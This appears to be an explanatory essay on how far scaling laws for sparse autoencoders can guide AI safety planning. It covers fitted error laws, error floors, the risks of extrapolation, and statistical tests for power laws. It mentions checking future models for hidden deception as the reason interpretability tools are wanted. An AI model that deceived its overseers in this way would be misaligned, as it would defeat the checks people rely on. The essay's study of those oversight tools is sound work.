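# How far to trust scaling laws for interpretability tools in planning AI safety work

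## What is a scaling law for an interpretability tool, and what would a safety plan use it for?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of separate components, which people can then try to read one at a time. A scaling law for this tool is a formula, fitted to finished training runs, that relates the tool's error to its size, the number of components in use at once, or the computing power used to train it. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published laws of this kind in 2024. A developer who hopes to check a future model for hidden deception would want to use such a law to predict how good the tool will be and how much computing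 power it will take to train.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists are called activations. Most interpretability work treats a list of d numbers as a point in a d-dimensional space. The subject model is the language model that researchers are trying to interpret.

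A feature is a property or concept that the subject model represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French". The term is hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which admits arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people can understand, which excludes concepts that people have not yet grasped. The third, which the paper loosely adopts, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Most work in the field also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength.

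If all those directions had to be at right angles to one another, a space of d dimensions could hold only d features. Small networks can exceed that limit. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing more features than dimensions into a space is called superposition. It causes interference, because when directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because they are seldom present together. Large spaces can also hold many more features this way, because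 the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores the first minus the second. A positive result means the first feature is present, and a negative result means the second is. The scheme fails only when both features occur together, because they cancel out. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one input in ten thousand, and a simple nonlinear decoder recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each feature. A linear readout recovers at most 50 percent. The features in this example are known from the start, but in a trained language model researchers have to estimate them from the activations.

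### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder makes that estimate by learning to rebuild activations from a few parts. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, an activation x passes through an encoder and a decoder:

Encoder: z = TopK(E(x − b))

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖²

Here b is a learned offset. The matrix E has one row for each latent, or unit of the autoencoder, so multiplying by E gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of the matrix D is one latent's direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies the direction of each remaining latent by its score and adds these up. The result, x̂, is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the loss, which is the squared distance between x and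 x̂, over a very large number of activations. The loss does not measure meaning, and a latent may or may not correspond to one feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat recovering true structure as separate from reconstruction in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied an older design, which uses a penalty to achieve sparsity, to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder sets negative scores to zero, and the loss includes a penalty on the total strength of all active latents, so the number of active latents depends on the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK because it fixes that number directly, and because the penalty also shrinks latents that should stay active. Templeton and colleagues call the latents themselves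 "features", which can confuse readers.

For example, suppose that each activation has two numbers, the offset is zero, and the autoencoder has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the activation, and TopK keeps only the highest score (k = 1). For the activation (2, 4), the scores are 2, 4 and 4.4. TopK keeps the 4.4, and the decoder returns 4.4 times (0.6, 0.8), which is (2.64, 3.52). The squared distance from the original is 0.64. Without the third latent, the highest score would be 4, the decoder would return (0, 4), and the squared distance would be 4. Adding the third latent therefore cuts the squared error by 84%, even though only one latent is active in either case.

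The dictionary size, n, is the number of latents in the pool, here three. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents, and Gao and colleagues up to 16 million. The sparsity level, written k or L0, is the number of latents active on one token, and a lower number means a sparser description. In Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, the average number of latents active on a token was below 300.

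Gao and colleagues calculate the reconstruction error by dividing the mean squared distance by what it would be if the guess were always the average activation. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than that guess. If the average in the example is (0, 0), its squared distance from this activation is 20, so the error is 0.64/20, or 0.032, with three latents and 0.20 with two. Many papers, such as *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), instead report the explained variance, which is one minus this error. Others divide by a different quantity, so errors from different papers are not always on the same scale. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides by the squared length of the activation itself.

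Dictionary size can also overstate the number of working latents, because it includes dead latents, which stay inactive over a long test sample, usually ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found about 2 percent dead latents in their dictionary of 1 million, 35 percent at 4 million and 65 percent at 34 million, which leaves about 12 million working latents in the largest. Gao and colleagues found up to 90 percent dead latents without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 percent in their dictionary of 16 million by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

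### Power laws, exponents, floors and extrapolation

A power law is a relation in which one quantity equals a constant times another quantity raised to a fixed power. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line. For sparse autoencoders the relation usually needs one more term. In the notation of Zaher and colleagues, the error L at dictionary size n is

L(n) = A · n^(−α) + B

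The width exponent, α, sets how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows. B is the floor, or irreducible error, which would remain however large the dictionary became. The part above the floor, A · n^(−α), is the reducible error, and only this part follows a pure power law. Gao and colleagues found that a floor term substantially improved their fits. A curve can also plot error against training compute instead of dictionary size. It then shows the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, whereas a curve over dictionary size normally assumes that each autoencoder has trained until it stops improving.

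On an invented curve with A = 12.65, α = 0.5 and B = 0.10, each fourfold increase in dictionary size halves the reducible error. With α = 0.1, the same halving would take a dictionary about a thousand times larger. The last column of the table shows what a team would forecast if it had results only at 4,000 and 16,000 latents and drew a straight line through them on logarithmic axes, assuming the error has no floor.

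| Dictionary size | Reducible error | Total error | Forecast without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 4,000 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 16,000 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 64,000 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| 256,000 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.089 |
| 1,024,000 | 0.013 | 0.113 | 0.059 |

The two curves agree exactly on the team's data. At 64,000 latents they differ by less than 0.02. At 256,000 the forecast error is already below 0.10, while the true curve stays above 0.10 at every dictionary size. Using a fitted curve outside the range of its data is called extrapolation. A wrong formula may still give a usable forecast one step beyond the data, even if its forecast three steps out is badly wrong.

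### Four planning decisions

How far a planner has to extrapolate beyond the data depends on the decision. Choosing settings for the next training run requires the least extrapolation. Templeton and colleagues used a scaling analysis to pick the number of training steps for their dictionary of 34 million latents. They also found that the best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) fell roughly as a power law in compute, so they extended that trend to the larger runs and tried a narrow range of values around it. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) examines how many distinct activations a team must store if it can replay them during training. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 1.28 billion training presentations, storing 20 to 40 million activations came within 0.005 of the best explained variance and cut storage by a factor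 of 32 to 64. A dictionary eight times larger needed 160 to 320 million.

Decisions like these stay on one subject model and one layer, at sizes inside the measured range or a step above it, and the finished run soon shows whether the choice was right. But the same fit can also include a number extrapolated far beyond the data. Koriagin and colleagues' law has a ceiling for explained variance of 0.760, while the best value they observed in their main experiments was 0.7197. Their storage rule does not depend on that ceiling, but a plan that counted on reaching it would rely on the extrapolation.

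Budgeting compute for a larger dictionary on the same subject model requires extrapolating further. Planners need to know how much error a tenfold or hundredfold budget would remove, and whether that is worth the money. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an idea of how much larger dictionaries might need to be. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The real gap is probably wider than the thirtyfold these figures suggest, because the 30 million seems to include dead latents.

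Thirty times as many latents would take far more than thirty times the compute to train. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and Gao and colleagues found on GPT-4 that the number of tokens needed to finish training rose roughly as the 0.65 power of dictionary size. Thirty times the latents would therefore need about nine times the tokens and some 270 times the compute. This estimate is rough because it applies a trend from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, and because Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break at some size, since each latent would otherwise get almost no training signal. The subject model stays the same, so the planner extrapolates only in dictionary size and compute, though by a factor of ten or more in each.

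Forecasting how well a larger future model can be interpreted also means extrapolating to a different subject model. Gao and colleagues tested this directly on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. At k = 32, larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Before a future model exists, there are no measurements from it, so a forecast has to assume that this pattern holds at a size outside the series, and possibly for a new architecture and new training methods. It may also have to assume that the pattern holds at other layers, since the original law for GPT-4 comes from a single layer, as Zaher and colleagues point out.

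A safety plan would extrapolate a scaling law furthest when deciding whether a safety argument can rely on the tool by a given date. Before a release, a developer might want to argue that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, using interpretability as part of the evidence. Templeton and colleagues hoped interpretability could eventually support this kind of argument, but stressed that their results did not show any feature to be useful for safety. Amodei said Anthropic's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

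In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a narrower goal, recorded in its *Previous goals*. By October 1, 2026, its alignment assessments, which check models for misaligned behaviour, would draw on interpretability to get meaningful signal beyond what behavioural tests alone provide. Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of the assessments but only moderate confidence in this one, partly because interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before release. On October 19 it reported that all its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include interpretability evidence, and it retired the goal in its current form. It gave no figure for how much this evidence had added to the behavioural tests.

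These commitments cover interpretability as a whole, of which sparse autoencoders are only one method. The leading teams have also changed their goals for the field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems of direct practical use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully breaking models down into components towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

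To base a dated safety argument on a reconstruction curve, a planner must predict the error on a model that nobody has trained yet, then show that this error is low enough for the tool to catch a particular problem, such as deception. To set the date, the planner must also forecast budgets and working time, because a scaling law relates error to latents or compute, not to years. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that develop AI, as soon as early 2027.

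## Which scaling laws have been reported for sparse autoencoders?

The most complete laws come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who posted them as a preprint in June 2024 and published them at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. One law relates error to compute, and the other relates error to dictionary size and sparsity level. Gao and colleagues fitted both to TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-4's residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. They took activations from five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected to find many features not yet specialized for predicting the next token. Their text came in stretches of 64 tokens, which they concede may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

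### Error against compute

The compute law is

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

L is the reconstruction error, and C is compute as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. The compute axis of the published plot runs from about a billionth to about a hundred-thousandth of that amount, with dictionaries of roughly ten thousand to ten million latents. The formula gives an error of 0.41 at the lower end and 0.24 at the upper end, so using ten thousand times the compute reduces the error by about 0.17. The smallest runs deviate from the trend.

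An exponent of 0.084 is so small that halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times the compute. For a run at the upper end of the plotted range, that increase would mean using almost 4 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute to train one autoencoder for one layer. The total error would then be about 0.16, because the floor of 0.09 would remain.

To find a point on this curve, a team fixes a compute budget and looks for the combination of dictionary size and training length with the lowest error. A larger dictionary uses more compute per step, so fewer steps fit in the budget. The autoencoder does not have to be trained until it stops improving. The method comes from language model pretraining, where it makes sense because the developer wants accurate predictions, which is what the loss measures.

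Gao and colleagues call the same approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, because researchers train an autoencoder to get its latents and have little use for the rebuilt activations. Comparing errors between dictionaries of different sizes is also unfair, because a larger dictionary has an easier task. With 32 active latents (k = 32), recording which ones are active takes about 330 bits if the dictionary has 16,384 latents, and about 650 bits if it has 16.8 million. The active latents in the larger dictionary can therefore carry more information about each activation, so its error can fall even if its latents are no more meaningful. An infinitely large dictionary with a latent for every possible direction could rebuild every activation perfectly using one active latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

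### Error at convergence

The alternative is to train every autoencoder until it stops improving, within a small tolerance. This gives the best reconstruction that the training method can achieve at a given dictionary size when compute is not a constraint. In practice, Gao and colleagues would stop training somewhere between the two. The best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed budget, so a team cannot simply extend the runs from one series to produce the other.

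For autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, the joint law in dictionary size n and sparsity level k is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first exponential is the reducible error. At any fixed k, it falls as a power law in n with an exponent of 0.017 + 0.042 ln k. This exponent rises with k, so enlarging the dictionary helps more when more latents are active. The second exponential is the irreducible error, which depends only on k. The plotted data cover sparsity levels from 32 to 512 and dictionaries of very roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents. The law applies only while k is small compared with the activation's dimension, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches it.

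At k = 32, ln k is 3.466. The width exponent is then 0.163, the floor is 0.199, and the law reduces to

L(n, 32) = 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.199

| Latents | Reducible error | Total error | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 | near the upper end |
| 1.05 million | 0.157 | 0.356 | about 10 times beyond |
| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.299 | about 170 times beyond |
| 1.07 billion | 0.051 | 0.250 | about 10,000 times beyond |

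The last digit depends on how the published coefficients were rounded. Only the first row describes sizes like those in the fit. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, but Gao and colleagues left it out of this series because they lacked the compute to train it to convergence. Its error therefore can't be used to test the 0.299 in the table.

Halving the reducible error at k = 32 takes about 70 times as many latents. The tokens needed for convergence grow as roughly the 0.65 power of the number of latents, so training would take about 16 times the tokens and some 1,100 times the compute. The 0.65 exponent is a noisy estimate because the team tried only a coarse set of learning rates.

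Other sparsity levels give quite different numbers:

| k | Width exponent | Floor | Error at 131,072 latents | Increase in latents that halves the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.419 | 71 times |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.374 | 37 times |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.336 | 23 times |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.302 | 16 times |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.272 | 12 times |

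Reducing error takes a far smaller increase in k than in dictionary size. At 131,072 latents, raising k from 32 to 512 lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.27. Reaching 0.27 at k = 32 would take nearly 120 million latents, according to the same formula. But at k = 512, a person who wants to understand one token has sixteen times as many active latents to read. A forecast of reconstruction error is therefore of little use unless it also includes the sparsity level.

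The exponent also depends on the autoencoder's design. Gao and colleagues found that, with about 128 active latents, error fell more steeply with dictionary size for TopK autoencoders than for the older, penalty-based design.

The compute law and the joint law describe the same layer of the same subject model, but they give different floors, meaning the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The floor is 0.09 under the compute law and about twice that under the joint law, which gives 0.157 to 0.199 for the sparsity levels in its range. The joint law would give a floor of 0.09 only if k were around 360,000, far outside the range where the law applies.

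### Anthropic's compute analyses

The idea of fitting autoencoders to a compute budget came from Anthropic, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) is a collection of informal research notes, which Anthropic asked readers to treat like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. In one note, Jack Lindsey and four colleagues describe a case study on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer language model. They varied the number of latents and training steps, held the other settings fixed, and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

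Anthropic's loss was the squared reconstruction error plus five times the sparsity penalty, so it could fall because the reconstruction improved, because the latents were less strongly active, or both. Anthropic cautions that losses with different penalty coefficients are not comparable. The number of latents active on each token can also change with little effect on the loss. In some cases, training half as many latents for twice as long changed the squared error and the penalty by less than 1 percent, yet cut the number of active latents by 30 percent. Two such runs would look nearly identical on a plot of loss against compute, although one describes each token with fewer latents.

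The same notes show how strongly the choice of penalty affects the reconstruction error. On the residual stream of a four-layer model, with 131,072 latents:

| Penalty coefficient | Average active latents | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.255 |

The settings in the middle row nearly match a case in OpenAI's joint law, which gives an error of 0.419 for GPT-4 with the same number of latents and k = 32. The layers, training data and autoencoder designs differ, so the gap in error may not be due only to the size of the subject model. Still, a planner who used error levels from a four-layer model to predict those for GPT-4 would have been badly wrong.

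Anthropic expected the details of its trends to vary with the subject model, layer and training settings, but thought many of the qualitative trends would hold more broadly. It recommended extrapolating from small experiments to choose the settings for expensive runs. It also recommended continuing to inspect the latents directly, because the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and "may break down at sufficient scale".

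Templeton and colleagues then did the same analysis on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Over the range they tested, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute when each compute budget was paired with its best dictionary size and number of training steps. Both also grew approximately as power laws. Dictionary size grew somewhat faster, though they warned that this might change at higher budgets.

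Compute is proportional to latents multiplied by steps, so the exponents of these last two trends must add up to one. If the exponents were equal, ten times the compute would mean 3.2 times the latents and 3.2 times the steps. Anthropic's result implies somewhat more latents and somewhat fewer steps. OpenAI's figures for training to convergence also show latents growing faster, with ten times the compute allowing about 4 times the latents and 2.5 times the tokens.

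Templeton and colleagues published their curves without exponents, and they left the units off certain plots because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much a larger budget would lower the loss. Anthropic used the trends to set up the runs with 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The larger dictionaries reached lower losses, as the team had expected, and all three explained at least 65 percent of the variance.

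Despite these trends, most of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, a problem that tracking only the loss would not have revealed. They used a training method that Anthropic had reported on in April. Anthropic wrote then that fewer than 1 percent of its latents were dead at the end of training and that it had reached dictionaries of several million latents without trouble.

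### Later fits on other data

Outside the two companies, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted scaling laws for autoencoders trained on a different kind of activation, text embeddings. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which search engines can use to find similar texts. The team ran the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers through OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They then trained separate TopK autoencoders on each collection, with 3,072 to 12,288 latents and k from 16 to 128.

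They fitted a pure power law, with no floor, at each sparsity level:

| k | Width exponent, astrophysics | Width exponent, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

In the machine learning column, error falls faster with dictionary size when k is higher, as OpenAI found. In the astrophysics column, this holds only up to k = 64. At k = 128, the dictionary with 6,144 latents did slightly worse than the one with 4,608 (0.105 against 0.103), and with only five sizes per fit, one such irregularity can shift the exponent. For error against compute, O'Neill and colleagues report exponents from 0.11 at k = 16 to 0.16 at k = 64. They describe the scaling as precise, and their fits explain more than 93 percent of the variation, but the largest dictionary was only four times the size of the smallest.

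Training these autoencoders also used each astrophysics abstract about 50 times and each machine learning abstract almost 90 times, over about 13,200 steps of 1,024 abstracts each. OpenAI's law has no term for repeated data, which makes a direct comparison harder.

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) also reports power laws on artificial text. The autoencoders were trained on language models that had learned formal grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of symbols. For each set of TopK autoencoders, reconstruction loss followed a power law in dictionary size. Performance was also highly sensitive to inductive biases, the assumptions built into an autoencoder's design. A clean power law can evidently appear without the richness of natural language, so finding one is weak evidence that an autoencoder has captured that richness.

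Two larger sets of fits appeared in 2026. Zaher and colleagues used 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, to fit a separate law at each of 68 layers. Most layers shared only two dictionary sizes, which is enough to calculate a slope but not a floor, so the main fits have no floor.

Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, all with an average of 32 active latents. They covered every combination of four dictionary sizes, three training lengths and eight amounts of distinct data. Their law predicts explained variance instead of error:

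EV = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^(−0.486) − 0.440 · N^(−0.477)

D is the dictionary size and N the effective number of training activations. The second term is how much a limited dictionary worsens the result, and the third is how much limited data does. The formula matches the measured values if D is in thousands and N in millions. For example, it gives 0.715 for 128,000 latents and 1.28 billion fresh activations, and the best run at that size and training length reached 0.720.

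Effective data means data after a discount for repetition. If a team stores U distinct activations and replays each one R extra times, the law counts them as

N = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where R* sets how quickly replay loses its value. For small R, a replayed activation is almost as good as a new one. For large R, N levels off at U · (1 + R*), and further replay adds almost nothing. The fitted R* is about 24 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and about 8 for one of 128,000, so larger dictionaries exhaust their data sooner. With 16,000 latents, 20 million activations used 64 times each count as roughly 470 million fresh ones, although the optimizer processes 1.28 billion. Separating data from dictionary size in this way is useful for planning, because a disappointing run can have too few latents or too little data, and the remedies differ.

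### Power laws inside a single dictionary

Some papers use "power law" for a different relation. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents within a dictionary by importance and examined how quickly importance falls with rank. They wanted to cut a trained dictionary down to its most useful latents, so that one training run could supply several sizes. They used three TopK autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B.

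A latent's average squared activation fell as a power of its rank, with an exponent of 1.03 to 1.27, and how often it was active fell with an exponent of 1.00 to 1.20. Both relations held only roughly, and only in the middle of the ranking. The least important latents were weaker and rarer than a power law predicts. Keeping the latents with the highest average squared activation gave the best reconstruction at every size tested.

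These exponents describe how unevenly error reduction is divided among the latents of one dictionary, so they should not be tabulated with width exponents, which relate error to dictionary size. The two may be related, though. Suppose that the latent at rank i removes an amount of error proportional to i^(−s), with s a little above 1. The error that all latents beyond rank n would have removed is then proportional to n^(−(s−1)). For s between 1.03 and 1.27, this gives width exponents between 0.03 and 0.27, a range that includes most of the published values. The argument is rough, because it treats latents as independent and a small dictionary trained from scratch is not the same as a large one cut short. But it suggests that width exponents might be so low because importance declines only slowly with rank, which spreads much of the error over a very long tail of minor latents.

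*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) develops a theory from similar premises. It assumes that the frequency of features falls as a power of their rank and that the error on each feature falls as a power of the number of latents devoted to it, then derives how an ideal autoencoder would divide its latents among features. Because the theory assumes these power laws, it cannot explain where they come from.

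### Comparing the exponents

The fits for error against dictionary size, data or compute that come with usable details are these:

| Fit | Subject model and layer | Range | Form | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, compute | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | about 10^(−9) to 10^(−5) of pretraining compute | power law plus a floor of 0.09 | 0.084 |
| Gao and colleagues, joint | the same | roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, k from 32 to 512 | power law plus a floor that depends on k | 0.163 at k = 32, 0.279 at k = 512 |
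| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | used to set up runs of up to 34 million latents | power law in compute, for error plus penalty | not published |
| O'Neill and colleagues | text-embedding-3-small, final embedding | 3,072 to 12,288 latents, k from 16 to 128 | power law, no floor | 0.12 to 0.18 for latents, 0.11 to 0.16 for compute |
| Zaher and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers | at most layers, 16,000 and 65,000 latents (2B) or 16,000 and 128,000 (9B) | power law, no floor in the main fits | a separate one for each layer |
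| Koriagin and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 16,000 to 128,000 latents, k = 32 | ceiling minus a term for latents and a term for data | 0.486 for latents, 0.477 for data |

None of these scaling laws covers transcoders, which use sparse latents to predict a layer component's output from its input, or crosscoders, which share one set of latents across several layers or models. A team planning to use either would have to measure its own scaling curve.

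The width exponents at k = 32 range from 0.13 to 0.486, but most of that difference comes from the error floors. If 0.486 is right, halving the reducible error takes about 4 times as many latents, and if 0.163 is right, it takes about 70 times as many. Yet the total error falls at almost the same rate in both cases over the sizes where there are data. Between 16,000 and 128,000 latents, it fell from 0.347 to 0.280 in the longest runs by Koriagin and colleagues, an average slope of 0.10 on logarithmic axes. Over the same sizes, the joint law for GPT-4 goes from 0.507 to 0.419, a slope of 0.09.

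The exponents differ because each fit assumes a different error floor. Koriagin and colleagues' ceiling of 0.760 corresponds to a floor of 0.240, just under their best measured error of 0.280. This leaves little error to remove, so the remainder has to shrink quickly, which gives a high exponent. In the joint law for GPT-4 at k = 32, the floor is less than half of the error at 128,000 latents, and the rest shrinks slowly. Zaher and colleagues point out that leaving out a real floor makes the exponent too low. Judged by slope alone, the text embeddings (0.13 to 0.14 at k = 32) improved somewhat faster with dictionary size than either language model.

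The difference matters for extrapolation. The law for GPT-4 predicts that total error will fall by about 29 percent when the dictionary grows from 128,000 to 16.8 million latents. The law for Llama-3.1 8B predicts a drop of about 10 percent, provided the larger dictionary is trained on enough data. Both forecasts could be right because the subject models differ, but one would hardly have expected such a gap from the slopes that the two teams measured.

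## How do statisticians decide whether data follow a power law?

Scientists use the term "power law" for both distributions and scaling relations. A power-law distribution describes how often things of different sizes occur. For example, most American cities and towns are small, but a few have about a thousand times the average population, and the frequency of a population x falls roughly as x^(−α). A scaling relation describes how one quantity changes with another, such as a city's economic output with its population. The laws for sparse autoencoders are scaling relations.

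The best-known critique of power-law claims, *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), is about distributions, so it would apply directly to a claim about how often latents are active but only partly to a claim about reconstruction error. It mainly criticizes fitting straight lines on logarithmic axes, which is unreliable for distributions. Shalizi later used this method on city data in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), which explains that least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points, can reliably estimate a scaling relation, although its usual error bars can't be trusted.

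### Why straight lines mislead

The raw data for a distribution are just a list of sizes, so an analyst who wants to fit a line has to create the points first. The usual way is to sort the sizes into bins, count how many fall into each, and plot the counts on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line then gives the exponent. Clauset and colleagues tried several versions of this on 10,000 artificial numbers with a true exponent of 2.5:

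| Method | Estimated exponent | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram with equal bins | 1.39 | 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram with widening bins | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| Line through the cumulative curve | 2.4869 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 0.02 |

Both histogram estimates are badly wrong, even though their stated errors are small. The estimate from the cumulative curve, which plots the share of numbers at or above each size, is much closer, but it still misses the true value by more than forty times its stated error.

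Much of the trouble comes from the largest sizes, where bins hold few numbers, often one or none, and taking logarithms exaggerates the chance differences between them. The standard error formula also assumes that the points are independent and have bell-shaped scatter. Logarithms of counts do not scatter that way, and neighbouring points on a cumulative curve are not independent because they share most of their data.

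Scaling relations avoid most of these problems because each point has its own measured value. But a high R², the share of variation a fitted line explains, is weak evidence for a power law in either case. Clauset and colleagues point out that other curves can look almost straight on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude.

### The recipe for distributions

Clauset and colleagues recommend estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. For continuous data the answer has a simple formula:

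α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

Here n is the number of observations at or above a lower cut-off, x_min, and the sum runs over those observations. Suppose the cut-off is 1 and the observations are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10. Their natural logarithms add up to 4.68, so the estimate is 1 + 5/4.68, or 2.07. Its standard error is roughly (α̂ − 1)/√n, which is 0.48 here. Five observations are far too few, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50.

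The analyst also has to choose the cut-off, because few real quantities follow a power law at all sizes. A cut-off that is too low includes data that do not follow the law, and one that is too high discards good data. Under the recipe, the analyst tries each possible cut-off, fits the exponent, and measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted law, then keeps the cut-off with the smallest gap. In tests on artificial data, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above the cut-off.

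These steps always produce a fit, even when the data are nothing like a power law. To test the fit, the analyst generates a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted law above the cut-off and resemble the real data below it, then fits a new power law to each set and measures the gap between the set and its fit. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or lower. A higher p-value means the data are consistent with a power law, but it doesn't prove that they follow one, because a small sample from some other distribution can easily pass the test.

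The last step is to compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal (in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve), the exponential, the stretched exponential, and a power law with a cut-off that makes the very largest sizes rarer. For each alternative, the analyst divides the probability of the data under the power law by their probability under the alternative, then takes the logarithm. The result is positive if the power law fits better and negative if the alternative does. A further test checks whether the difference could be due to chance, in which case the data are not enough to choose between the two.

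Clauset and colleagues applied the recipe to 24 data sets that people had claimed to follow power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test and seven failed. Comparing them with rivals left far fewer clear cases:

| Support for a power law | Data sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good: it fits and no rival is plausible | 1 | word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* |
| Moderate: it fits, but so do rivals | 10 | city populations, deaths in terrorist attacks, citations |
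| Better with a cut-off at the largest sizes | 10 | solar flares, telephone calls, earthquakes |
| None | 3 | wealth of the richest Americans, sizes of web downloads |

The lognormal distribution was especially hard to rule out. The tests ruled it out for only one data set, the web downloads, which did not fit a power law either.

Telling a power law from a lognormal is harder still when researchers have only counts for ranges of sizes, called bins. Virkar and Clauset (*Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data*, 2014) adapted the recipe to such data and tested it on artificial lognormal samples. Samples of up to about 300 points typically passed as power laws, and wider bins raised the number of points needed to reject a power law.

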